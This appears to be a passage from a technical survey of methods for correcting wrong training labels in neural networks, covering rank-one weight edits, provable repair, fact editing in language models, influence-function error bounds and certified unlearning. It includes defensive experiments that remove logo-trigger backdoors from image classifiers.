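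Santurkar and colleagues also used more data than a single pair. They chose the layer and other settings using a larger study, in which software changed the texture of objects and backgrounds in existing datasets. They set aside 30% of the changed images for these choices. With three pairs from one class, editing often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped the class that supplied the pairs but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

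### Choosing the layer

The same edit can work well in one layer and poorly in another. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that the best layer varied with the dataset and the fault. They choose the layer using a single pair of images, without a separate validation study for each fault.

Let $\tilde x$ be a corrupted image, such as a photograph with a logo on it, and $x$ the same image without the logo. The method blends gradually from $\tilde x$ to $x$ and measures how much each feature in a layer contributes to the change in the prediction $f$. If $a_i$ is the output of feature $i$, its contribution is

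$$M_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(\tilde x)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\Big(\tilde x + \alpha(x - \tilde x)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

In principle the contributions in any layer add up to the same total, $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$, so layers of different sizes can be compared. The program then reweights the contributions using the statistics of the keys that determine the edit direction, which favours layers where a rank-one edit can act on the features responsible. The program edits the highest-scoring layer to map the corrupted image's keys to the clean image's values, then measures the remaining difference between the two predictions. If the difference is still too large, it scores the layers again and may edit a different one. It stops once the two predictions are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen by a set amount (three percentage points in the backdoor tests).

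To check the scores, Yang and colleagues edited every candidate layer separately and ranked the results. The method's first choice was the best layer in 80% of cases for two standard image networks and in 50% for a third, but they tested only five models of each standard type and two of the third. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) found that the attention modules in these networks influence predictions more than the modules that earlier methods had edited.

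### Removing a backdoor with one clean image

Yang and colleagues' backdoor experiments resemble the problem of wrong training labels. They added a faint Firefox logo to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.1% of those in ImageNet, and relabeled these images as a class of their choice. The trained models then assigned almost any image with the logo to that class. In the table, attack success is the percentage of logo images assigned to the chosen class.

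| Model | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | none | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Edited in the last layer | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Edited in chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
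| Edited in chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

One clean image was enough to disable the backdoor almost completely. On ImageNet, the one-image edit reduced accuracy by 2.3 points, more than the simpler edit to the last layer, but using twenty images recovered most of that loss. With a different logo, one image reduced attack success on ImageNet from 78.24% to 6.15%. An edit based on a logo in one corner also worked when the logo was elsewhere, reducing attack success from over 99% to less than 10% in each position tested. But that model had been trained on images with the logo in all those positions, so the test doesn't cover positions absent from training.

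In another set of experiments, the labels were right but half or more of the images in one class carried the logo, much like the knees from the hospital group's scanner. On ImageNet, the uncorrected model recognised 91.66% of that class's images with the logo and 81.25% without it. Editing with one pair reduced the gap from about 10 points to 4, and editing with twenty pairs reduced it to 2. Fine-tuning on twenty images left the gap unchanged and lowered accuracy on both sets. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so if the test images came from there, a two-point difference amounts to one image.

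The skin-lesion test used a naturally occurring fault. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, some benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and a model trained to separate benign from malignant lesions learns to rely on the patch. Its accuracy was 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them. Yang and colleagues covered the patches in ten photographs with skin copied from elsewhere in the same picture, then edited the model using the pairs of original and altered photographs. After the edit, accuracy was 62.5% with patches and 61.0% without, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. Fine-tuning on twenty cleaned images left a gap of 11.5 points between images with and without patches.

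The edit removed the model's reliance on patches but did not make it any better at judging lesions without them. Only benign lesions in this collection have patches, so the test doesn't cover malignant lesions with patches, where the shortcut would be most dangerous. The edit did improve recognition on a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, where using ten clean images raised accuracy for the worst-recognised group from 62.90% to 69.18%.

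The comparison with fine-tuning is narrow, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer, on the same one to twenty clean images they used for the edits. This fairly tests what a developer can do with very little data, and editing the last layer alone still worked much better. But the hospital group could fine-tune on its whole corrected dataset, as Warnecke and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues don't report trying this on the backdoor models, and they report no model retrained without the false labels.

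In practice, the edit also needs more than one image. The program uses a sample of ordinary images to compute $C$ and labelled images to check overall accuracy after each round. Someone must also notice the fault and make a clean copy before the edit. Yang and colleagues leave diagnosis and data cleaning to future work, and they tested only image models.

Their theoretical explanation for why one image suffices is less convincing than the results. They argue that an edit does less damage if the corrupted key lies within the span of the existing keys, which holds here because the training data included corrupted images. The 2×2 example suggests the opposite. If (1,0) were the only existing key, (1,1) would lie partly outside the span, and an edit along the outside part, (0,1), does not change the output for (1,0). They also give a simpler reason. The model already responds correctly to the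 clean image, so the edit only has to connect the corrupted key to a value that the network can already use.

### Changing a fact in a language model

A false statement in a language model's training text, such as the wrong birthplace for a scientist, acts as a wrong label. In ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, the key is the model's internal representation of the scientist's name at one layer, and the value is what that layer contributes about the person. There is no clean copy of the input from which to read the right value, so ROME uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model name the right town. It then writes the key and value into the layer with the same rank-one formula, estimating $C$ from a sample of ordinary text.

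ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes thousands together. Put the new keys in the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the errors in their current values in the columns of $R$. If $C_0$ summarises the existing keys, the change that minimises the total squared error over old and new facts is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

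ROME forces its one new value to hold exactly, while MEMIT's formula compromises between old and new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. The edit to each layer corrects a fraction of the remaining error, and the program recomputes the later layers' inputs before editing them. Nawas, Tao and Thakur point out in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* that both methods need facts stated as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "was born in" and a town. A faulty tendency, such as marking spurs too readily, doesn't fit that form.

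*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old facts more strictly by confining the change to the null space of the existing keys, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them. In the first 2×2 example, the null space of the key (1,0) is the direction (0,1), and the edit along it left that key's output unchanged. A large sample of keys usually has some component in every direction, so in practice such a method has to treat directions where those components are very small as part of the null space.

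*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) instead writes a new fact into one spare unit of a layer, reading both the key and the value from the model's own parameters. This needs no text sample or gradient search, but each fact uses up a unit. Getting the new answer into the model's top ten raised the loss on other text by 0.0016, compared with 0.0681 for a rank-one edit without the gradient search. Researchers disagree about how far edits like these spread and what else they change.

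### Repairs with a guarantee

A rank-one edit sets the output of one layer, so the developer then has to test whether the final prediction is right. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) instead gives a method that guarantees the final predictions for a chosen list of inputs. The method finds the smallest change to one layer that gives every listed input its required output, or proves that no such change exists.

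In a network whose units switch off when their input is negative, the effect of changing a weight is hard to predict because the change can switch units on or off as well as alter what the active units pass on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. One keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, while the other uses the edited weights to calculate the output. Because the edits don't affect which units are on, the output depends linearly on the changes to any one layer, and standard linear programming software can find the smallest change that corrects the error.

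In their small example, a network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The first condition requires $\Delta_2$ to be at least 0.6. The total change is then smallest when $\Delta_2$ is 0.6 and $\Delta_3$ is about 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

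Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters on 752 difficult photographs, of which it had recognised 18.6%. The repaired classifier got all of them right, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning all the weights until the classifier got every difficult photograph right lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points and took over an hour, compared with eight and a half minutes for the repair. The repair figures are for the layer where the repair reduced accuracy least. Of the ten layers tried, a repair was possible in seven and provably impossible in two, and the program ran out of time on the last.

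The guarantee can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every degree of fog between a clear image of a digit and a foggy one. After a repair based on 100 such series, accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to between 62% and 66%, depending on which layer was repaired. One of the two fine-tuning runs on the same data reached about 80%. It lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 to 5.9 for the repairs, but the other run lowered it by 31 points. With the right settings, fine-tuning can generalise better than repair, but it is sensitive to those settings and comes with no guarantee.

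For the hospital group, a repair would ensure that the model no longer predicts spurs on the several hundred relabelled knees. It would not guarantee correct predictions for new patients, and if the reviewer had relabelled a knee wrongly, the repaired model would reproduce that mistake.

Keeping two copies enlarges the network. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) repairs the network without changing its design, while *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds small patch networks whose effect fades to zero away from the faulty inputs. Guaranteeing a repair across a whole region of inputs still takes a lot of computation. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tao and colleagues' method needed over 10,000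 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for a region with 16 dimensions. The 2025 method edits early layers, which extract features, and repaired all 36 violations of safety rules in one test, compared with 8 for the best earlier method. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) reduces the computation by calculating bounds on the output that stay linear in the new parameters. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) constrains the network's gradients to limit how strongly chosen inputs can affect its output, which might help correct a model that relies on a shortcut like the scanner's logo.

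Large models have so far needed repairs close to the output. Nawas and colleagues changed only the last layer of vision transformers, and only the weights for classes on the repair list. They repaired up to 10,000 weather-damaged images while lowering ordinary accuracy by at most 0.05 points. Accuracy on similar images that were not on the list rose by 31 to 45 points. The same repair lowered accuracy by 11 points on an older type of image network, and Nawas and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

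In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit the second-to-last layer of two small language models that classify text. Their method requires the right answer on each misclassified text and preserves the existing answers on a second list of texts. It relies on a linear approximation, so they check the results on the real network afterwards. The repaired models classified all the misclassified texts correctly and resisted new attacks of the same kinds better than before. But on other texts that the models had classified correctly just before the repair, accuracy fell to 91–93% in one task and 84–86% in the other. Without the second list, it fell to near zero, so a developer needs many texts that the model already classifies correctly as well as the ones to be fixed.

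## How far the estimate lands from the retrained model

Developers use weight edits and provable repairs to correct chosen outputs, so they judge these methods by testing those outputs and looking for damage elsewhere. The one-step updates are meant to approximate the retrained model, so their error is the difference between the updated model and the retrained one. Researchers can calculate this error for very simple models and bound it for somewhat larger ones. In deep networks they can only measure it, and they disagree about what the measurements mean.

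### Two separate errors

The influence-function update takes a single step from the old parameters, using the Hessian of the loss on the old data. The step can miss the new minimum because the curvature of the loss may change between the old parameters and that minimum. The corrected data may also give a different Hessian, even at the old parameters.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, separate these errors by inserting the Newton step between the estimate and the truth. A Newton step uses the Hessian of the new data, so only the changing curvature affects it. They apply the split to predictions, and it works equally well for parameters:

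$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} - \theta_{\text{influence}} = \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{retrained}} - \theta_{\text{Newton}})}_{\text{Newton error}} + \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{Newton}} - \theta_{\text{influence}})}_{\text{Hessian error}}$$

Deleting a record usually causes both errors. Correcting a label often causes only the Newton error, because the Hessian of some common losses does not depend on the label. For example, squared-error loss, $\tfrac12(\theta^\top x - y)^2$, has gradient $x(\theta^\top x - y)$ and Hessian $xx^\top$, which does not contain $y$.

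The same is true of the last layer of most classifiers. This layer computes a score for each class, $s = Wx$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$. If $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, the cross-entropy loss and its derivatives are

$$\ell = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial s^2} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

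The label is a constant term in the gradient, so it disappears from the second derivative. Because the scores are linear in $W$, the Hessian of the whole layer combines the last matrix with $xx^\top$ and doesn't contain the label either.

In a deep network the scores are not linear in the parameters, so the Hessian has a further term, $\sum_c (p_c - y_c)\nabla^2 s_c$, which depends on the label. Developers often drop this term and use what remains, called the Gauss–Newton matrix. Correcting a label changes the true Hessian but not this matrix, so using it does not remove the Hessian error.

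In the earlier three-point example, using an influence function to delete the bad point gave a slope of 0.587 instead of 1. The entire shortfall of 0.413 is Hessian error. A correction also causes Hessian error if it changes inputs as well as labels. For example, replacing a telephone number in a language model's training text changes both.

### An example in which the Newton error grows

A logistic model with one parameter, $b$, gives every knee the same probability of spurs, $p = 1/(1+e^{-b})$. If 50 of 100 training knees have a spur label, training sets $b$ to 0 and $p$ to 0.5. A reviewer then finds that $k$ of the knees labelled clear have spurs.

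Each correction changes the gradient by −1, and the Hessian is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the update moves $b$ to $k/25$. Retraining sets $b$ to the log of the new odds, $\ln\frac{50+k}{50-k}$. The table also shows what happens if the group deletes the same $k$ records.

| $k$ | Relabel: one-step estimate | Relabel: retrained | Delete: influence function | Delete: Newton step | Delete: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
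| 5 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.61 |

With five corrected labels, the estimate nearly matches the retrained model. With 40, it falls 27% short, and the model gives spurs a probability of 83% instead of 90%. Deletion by influence function does worse, covering only half the distance when $k$ is 40. Further Newton steps on the 40 corrected labels improve the estimate, bringing $b$ to 2.09 after the second step and 2.19 after the third, but each step needs a new gradient and Hessian.

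The hospital group has the opposite problem, because its false marks added spurs. Suppose 90 of the 100 knees have a spur label and 40 of those labels are false. The old model predicts spurs with a probability of 90%, so $b$ is 2.20 and the curvature is only 9. The update subtracts 40/9, or 4.44, which moves $b$ to −2.25, while retraining would give 0. The edited model therefore predicts spurs with a probability of about 10%, when the right figure is 50%. On the log-odds scale, the edited model is slightly further from the retrained model than the old one was.

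With 20 false labels among 70, the same update gives $b$ = −0.10, which is close enough to 0 for most purposes. The update overshoots badly when the correction is large and the starting model is confident, because the loss is flat there and the formula takes long steps. Damping would shorten the step. Adding 9 to the curvature brings $b$ to −0.02 in the bad case, but nobody could have chosen 9 without already knowing the retrained value.

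### Bounds and experiments for groups of records

For models with a single minimum, Koh, Ang and colleagues prove a limit on the Newton error after removing $k$ of $n$ records:

$$|\text{Newton error}| \le \frac{n\,k^2\,C_f\,C_H\,C_\ell^2}{(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3}$$

Here $C_H$ is the fastest rate at which a record's Hessian can change as the parameters change, and $C_\ell$ is the length of the largest gradient from any one record. $C_f$ measures how strongly the quantity of interest, such as a test prediction, changes with the parameters. The denominator contains the sum of the smallest curvature in any direction and the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty on large weights. Halving that sum makes the bound eight times larger. For squared-error loss the Hessian is constant, so $C_H$ and the Newton error are both zero.

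They then tested logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital readmissions and spam. From each, they removed 1,700 groups of records, ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the training set, and tried to make the formula fail by choosing groups of similar or influential records. The predicted effects ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were usually too small, sometimes by a large margin. The Newton step's estimates were close to the results of retraining on the datasets where they computed it, though less so for readmissions.

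Most of the error in those experiments was therefore Hessian error, which label corrections avoid in logistic regression. This is a good reason to expect corrections to be more accurate than deletions of the same records, although Koh, Ang and colleagues tested only deletions. They also constructed cases where the high correlation does not hold, so good rankings on real datasets are not guaranteed.

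Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give a cheap remedy for most of the Hessian error. Every record supplies part of the curvature, and deleting it takes that part away. When a model has about as many parameters as records, one record can supply much of the curvature in some direction. For logistic regression, its share is

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

and dividing the record's influence by $1-h_i$ turns it into the exact Newton step for deleting that record alone. In the three-point example, the bad point's share of the curvature is 9/14. Dividing by 5/14 lengthens the step from 0.230 to 0.643, which takes the slope to exactly 1.

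For several deletions, the method adds up the rescaled single steps and ignores how the records interact. Deleting the two good points instead and retraining on the remaining one would give a slope of 0. The ordinary influence function estimates 0.13, and the rescaled version estimates 0.05.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on image, text and audio tasks, using logistic regression on features from fixed, already trained networks. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the records. The rescaled estimates were almost always close to the retrained results and added negligible running time. The ordinary estimates usually understated the change, but the two kinds of estimate agreed when records far outnumbered parameters or the penalty was strong. In another test, they added a mislabelled image to the training set, such as a car labelled as a truck, and predicted how removing it would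 change the model's output for that image. The ordinary formula again underestimated the change.

A developer should not use this rescaling for label corrections, because the record and its curvature stay in the dataset, so there is nothing to compensate for. In the three-point example, applying the factor of 14/5 to the corrected label would push the slope to 2.16.

The older bounds are also far too pessimistic. They require strong curvature everywhere, even at parameters that training never comes near. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, require it only in a small region around the end of the Newton step. They then work out how the errors grow for logistic regression with $d$ parameters, when the features follow a normal distribution. For $k$ records deleted at random, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,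 the average errors are

$$\text{Newton error} \sim \frac{kd}{n^2}, \qquad \text{Hessian error} \sim \frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}$$

The ratio of the Hessian error to the Newton error is $\sqrt{k/d} + \sqrt{d/k}$, which is about ten with 100 parameters and one deleted record. Both errors are inversely proportional to the square of the dataset's size, while the update is inversely proportional to the size itself, so the errors shrink relative to the update as the dataset grows.

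For the worst possible choice of $k$ deleted records, the Newton error grows as $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$. Once $k$ is much larger than $d$, doubling the number of records roughly quadruples this error, whereas for random records it only doubles. Marks that one reader got wrong in the same way are likely to shift the parameters in a common direction, so the hospital group should expect an error between the random and worst cases.

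The proof assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both well below $\sqrt n$, which is about 190 for a dataset of 36,000 knees. Several hundred false marks exceed this limit, although Rubinstein and Hopkins see no reason for the behaviour to change abruptly there. Their theorem covers only deletions. A label correction in logistic regression has no Hessian error, but nobody has shown that its Newton error follows the same rates.

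All these results need a smooth loss. Some models use a penalty such as the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and changing one record can move a weight to or from zero. Fast approximations for such models usually assume that the same weights stay at zero. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out*, study this assumption when a model's error on new data is estimated by leaving out one record at a time. Although the assumption is often false, they prove that the error it introduces shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about as large as the estimate's statistical uncertainty. The result concerns an average over all records, so it does not guarantee that the parameters of one edited model are accurate.

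### The guarantee in the concept bottleneck papers

Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both state an error bound for the edited concept predictor, with essentially the same proof. Rearranged slightly, it reads

$$\|\hat g_{\text{retrained}} - \bar g\| \le \frac{C_H\,C^2}{2(\sigma'+\delta)^3} + \left(\frac{1}{\sigma'+\delta} + \frac{1}{\sigma+\delta}\right) C$$

$C$ is the length of the gradient contributed by the wrong annotations, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the smallest curvatures before and after their removal, and $\delta$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. $C_H$ is again a bound on how fast the Hessian can change, here for the whole loss.

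This objection comes from checking the proof line by line, not from a published critique. The part with $C^2$ bounds the Newton error and holds under the stated assumptions. (An intermediate line has an unnecessary factor of 2 that does not appear in the final statement.) The problem is in the rest of the bound, which is meant to cover the Hessian error.

Let $A$ be the Hessian after the removal, $B$ the Hessian before it, and $v$ the gradient of the removed annotations. The Newton step moves the parameters by $A^{-1}v$ and the influence function moves them by $B^{-1}v$, so the two differ by $(A^{-1} - B^{-1})v$. Both papers instead write $(A^{-1} + B^{-1})v$ and then bound each inverse separately, which produces the sum of two fractions above.

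The inequality remains true, because a difference can't be longer than the two lengths added together, but it no longer shows that the edit is useful. If a loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere, the distance from any point to its minimum is at most the length of the gradient at that point divided by $\mu$. On the reduced data, the gradient at the old parameters has length $C$ and the curvature is at least $\sigma'+\delta$. The same assumptions therefore guarantee that the uncorrected model is within $C/(\sigma'+\delta)$ of the retrained model, which is smaller than the published bound for the edited model.

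The three-point deletion shows the size of the gap. There $C$ is 45/14, the curvature falls from 14 to 5, and the Newton error is zero. The published bound comes to 0.87. The uncorrected slope is 0.64 from the retrained one, and the edited slope is 0.41 from it, so in this case the edit helps even though the bound cannot show it. Restoring the minus sign gives a better limit on the Hessian error:

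$$\|(A^{-1}-B^{-1})v\| \le \frac{\|B-A\|}{(\sigma'+\delta)(\sigma+\delta)}\,C$$

For the three points this is exactly 0.41. It would be zero for a label correction that left the Hessian unchanged. Both papers prove the bound only for removing the wrong annotations. They say the case of adding the right ones back follows similarly, but neither works it out.

Both papers conclude from the bound that stronger regularization makes the approximation more accurate, because the error falls in proportion to $1/\delta$. But the bound for the uncorrected model falls just as fast. A strong penalty pulls the old, edited and retrained models towards the same point, so they end up close together even without a correction. With the minus sign restored, the edited model's bound falls at least as fast as $1/\delta^2$, which would show an advantage for the edit when the penalty is strong.

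The proof also treats $\delta$ as part of the training loss, whereas the algorithm adds it as damping when inverting the Hessian. Hu and colleagues call the two essentially equivalent, which is true only if the developer trained the original model with the same penalty and would retrain with it too. Otherwise, damping shortens the update, but no matching penalty limits how far retraining moves the parameters.

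Even a repaired bound would not apply to the models in the experiments. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the concept predictor's parameters, which rules out multiple separate minima. But the concept predictor in both papers is a deep image network, and both papers acknowledge elsewhere that the loss of a concept bottleneck model is not convex. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured scores.

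### Disagreement over deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on datasets ranging from a small table of iris measurements to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the penalty on large weights, the network's design, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test image.

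In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments because they considered the proposed explanation for the failure unsettled. They also examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence estimates. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

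Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are mostly accurate, but for a different quantity than the result of retraining from scratch. They divide the gap between the estimate and the retrained model into five parts.

| Part of the gap | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula starts from the old parameters, while retraining starts from random ones |
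| Proximity | Damping keeps the new parameters near the old ones |
| Non-convergence | The old model had not reached a minimum, so retraining also reflects further training |
| Linearization | The formula follows a straight line where the true path is curved |
| Solver | The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

The Newton and Hessian errors are both forms of linearization error. In tests ranging from classification to language modelling, Bae and colleagues found that warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller. This may not hold for large corrections, because the logistic example shows that linearization error can grow quickly as more labels change.

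What the damped formula does approximate, as described earlier, is a model kept close to the old one. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function. Adapted to label corrections, the training problem it solves is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(s_i(\theta), s_i(\hat\theta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 + \frac1n\Big[\sum_{\tilde z\in\tilde Z}\ell(\tilde z;\theta) - \sum_{z\in Z}\ell(z;\theta)\Big]$$

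Here $s_i(\theta)$ is the network's output for record $i$, and $D$, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the output has moved from its old value. The middle term penalises movement of the parameters. The bracket replaces the wrong labels with the right ones. At the old parameters, $D$ and the middle term are both at their minimum, so the formula no longer needs a fully trained model. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise interprets the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for this altered problem.

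This is a good defence of using influence functions to find influential or mislabelled records, as Bae and colleagues intend, but a weaker defence of adding the estimate to a model's weights. With cross-entropy loss, the label of an unchanged record cancels out of $D$, leaving only the difference between the old and new predicted probabilities. The altered problem therefore pushes the prediction for each unchanged knee towards the old model's prediction, whereas retraining would push it towards the knee's label. If the false marks had led the old model to misread a correctly labelled healthy knee, retraining would tend to correct that misreading and the altered problem would tend to preserve it.

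Some of the five parts matter more than others for a correction. The warm start does no harm if the nearby minimum is as good as one reached from random weights, but Ash and Adams found that it is sometimes worse. The non-convergence gap is mostly harmless because the developer wants the effect of the new labels, not of longer training. Bae and colleagues consider influence functions more useful than retraining in this respect.

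Keeping the edited parameters close to the original ones reduces the correction. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, damping of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the full step by $h/(h+\lambda)$. In the three-point example, damping equal to the curvature of 14 would halve the step and leave the slope at 0.68 instead of 1. Strong damping can therefore make an edited model look safe on a general accuracy test while correcting very little.

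Bae and colleagues note that when the loss is quadratic, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to damping. A damped update should then resemble a short fine-tuning run from the old parameters. This would help explain why the two methods performed about equally well on Warnecke and colleagues' mislabelled photographs.

### A controlled test on language models

Much of the evidence for influence functions in large models consists of plausible-looking lists of influential texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test. They divided a training corpus into sentences with and without some property, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model learned the property, the influence scores for test sentences that depend on it should identify the training sentences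 withheld from the second model.

They applied this to four grammatical patterns, such as reflexive pronouns that must match their subject, and to facts about named people and places. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers compared three approximations of the Hessian, ranging from one that ignores curvature to K-FAC, the simpler relative of EK-FAC. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property itself. The results varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation.

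Facts have been particularly difficult to trace to training documents in earlier work. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. A developer using such scores to find the source of a false birthplace would often miss it.

The evaluation is encouraging about the direction of influence estimates but does not test their size. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled the gradients to a standard length before comparing them, so that a few very large gradients would not dominate the ranking. This removes the length, which a parameter update depends on. They also question whether retraining with one example removed is the ideal standard, because the result varies with the randomness of training and can miss effects that appear only when a whole group of examples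 is absent. Methods that retrace the training run may come closer to actual retraining, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because they do not scale well to many test sentences.

### Measuring and hiding the leftover gradient

A developer can check a one-step update without retraining by computing the gradient of the full loss on the corrected data. For a simple convex problem, this gradient is zero at the retrained model, so a nonzero gradient means the update has not reached it. If the curvature is at least $\mu$, the distance to the retrained parameters is at most the length of the gradient divided by $\mu$. The check takes about as much computation as one pass over the data.

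In the logistic example that began with 50 spur labels, correcting $k$ labels gives a gradient of $k$ on the corrected data before the update. After the update, the gradient is 0.02 for 5 corrected labels, 1.0 for 20 and 6.8 for 40. In the reversed example, where 40 of the 90 spur labels were false, the update slightly increases the gradient, from 40 to 40.4. The hospital group could see at once from this increase that the correction had failed, and either shorten the step or take another.

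Certified unlearning uses the same gradient to make a promise about privacy. The developer adds a random linear term, $b^\top\theta$, to the loss during the original training, drawing $b$ from a normal distribution. Write $\tilde L$ for the loss on the corrected data. Suppose that the update leaves a gradient of $r$ on the corrected loss, including the random term:

$$\nabla\tilde L(\theta_{\text{new}}) + b = r$$

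Moving $r$ to the left-hand side shows that $\theta_{\text{new}}$ exactly minimizes the corrected loss with $b - r$ as its random term. Full retraining with slightly different noise could therefore have produced the updated model. If $r$ is small compared with the usual size of $b$, then $b$ and $b - r$ are about equally likely, and someone who inspects the parameters cannot reliably tell an updated model from a retrained one.

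A certificate defines this closeness with two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta_c$. Apart from outcomes with a total probability of at most $\delta_c$, no result may be more than $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta_c$ = 1 in 100,000, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation nearly five times the largest possible leftover gradient. If we treat the leftovers above as the worst case, the noise would typically shift $b$ by about 0.003 for 5 corrected labels, 0.2 for 20 and 1.3 for 40. For 40 labels, that shift is more than half as large as the correction itself.

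Warnecke and colleagues offer certificates of this kind for models with strongly convex losses. They state their bound on the leftover gradient in terms of how far the features of the affected records change, so it does not give a figure for a changed label. The argument does carry over to labels, however. In logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, each corrected yes-or-no label changes the gradient by at most 1. If the only guaranteed curvature comes from a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the update for $k$ labels satisfies

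$$\|r\| \le \frac{0.048\,n\,k^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where 0.048 is half the fastest rate at which one record's curvature can change. This guarantee can be far too loose to use. Koh, Ang and colleagues' spam filter had 4,137 training emails and a penalty of 0.001 per email, so $\lambda$ is about 4.1. For a model of that size with suitably scaled inputs, the formula limits the leftover gradient from one corrected label to about 12, although the gradient before the update is at most 1. The actual leftover would probably be tiny, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case.

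If the group is correcting the model to improve diagnoses, it has no reason to add the noise, which can only make the predictions worse. The noise would matter if a patient's rights required hiding any sign that the training data had contained a wrong mark. The leftover gradient is useful in both cases, at least for a final logistic regression layer on top of fixed features. In a deep network, a small gradient shows only that the parameters are near a point where the loss is flat. That point may be far from the retrained model, and the corrected model may still reproduce some of the old errors.

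## When only some of the wrong labels are known

If the hospital group has found only half of its false spur marks, the corrected dataset still contains the other half. Retraining on that dataset teaches the model the same mistake again, and an update that matches the retrained model exactly reproduces the mistake.

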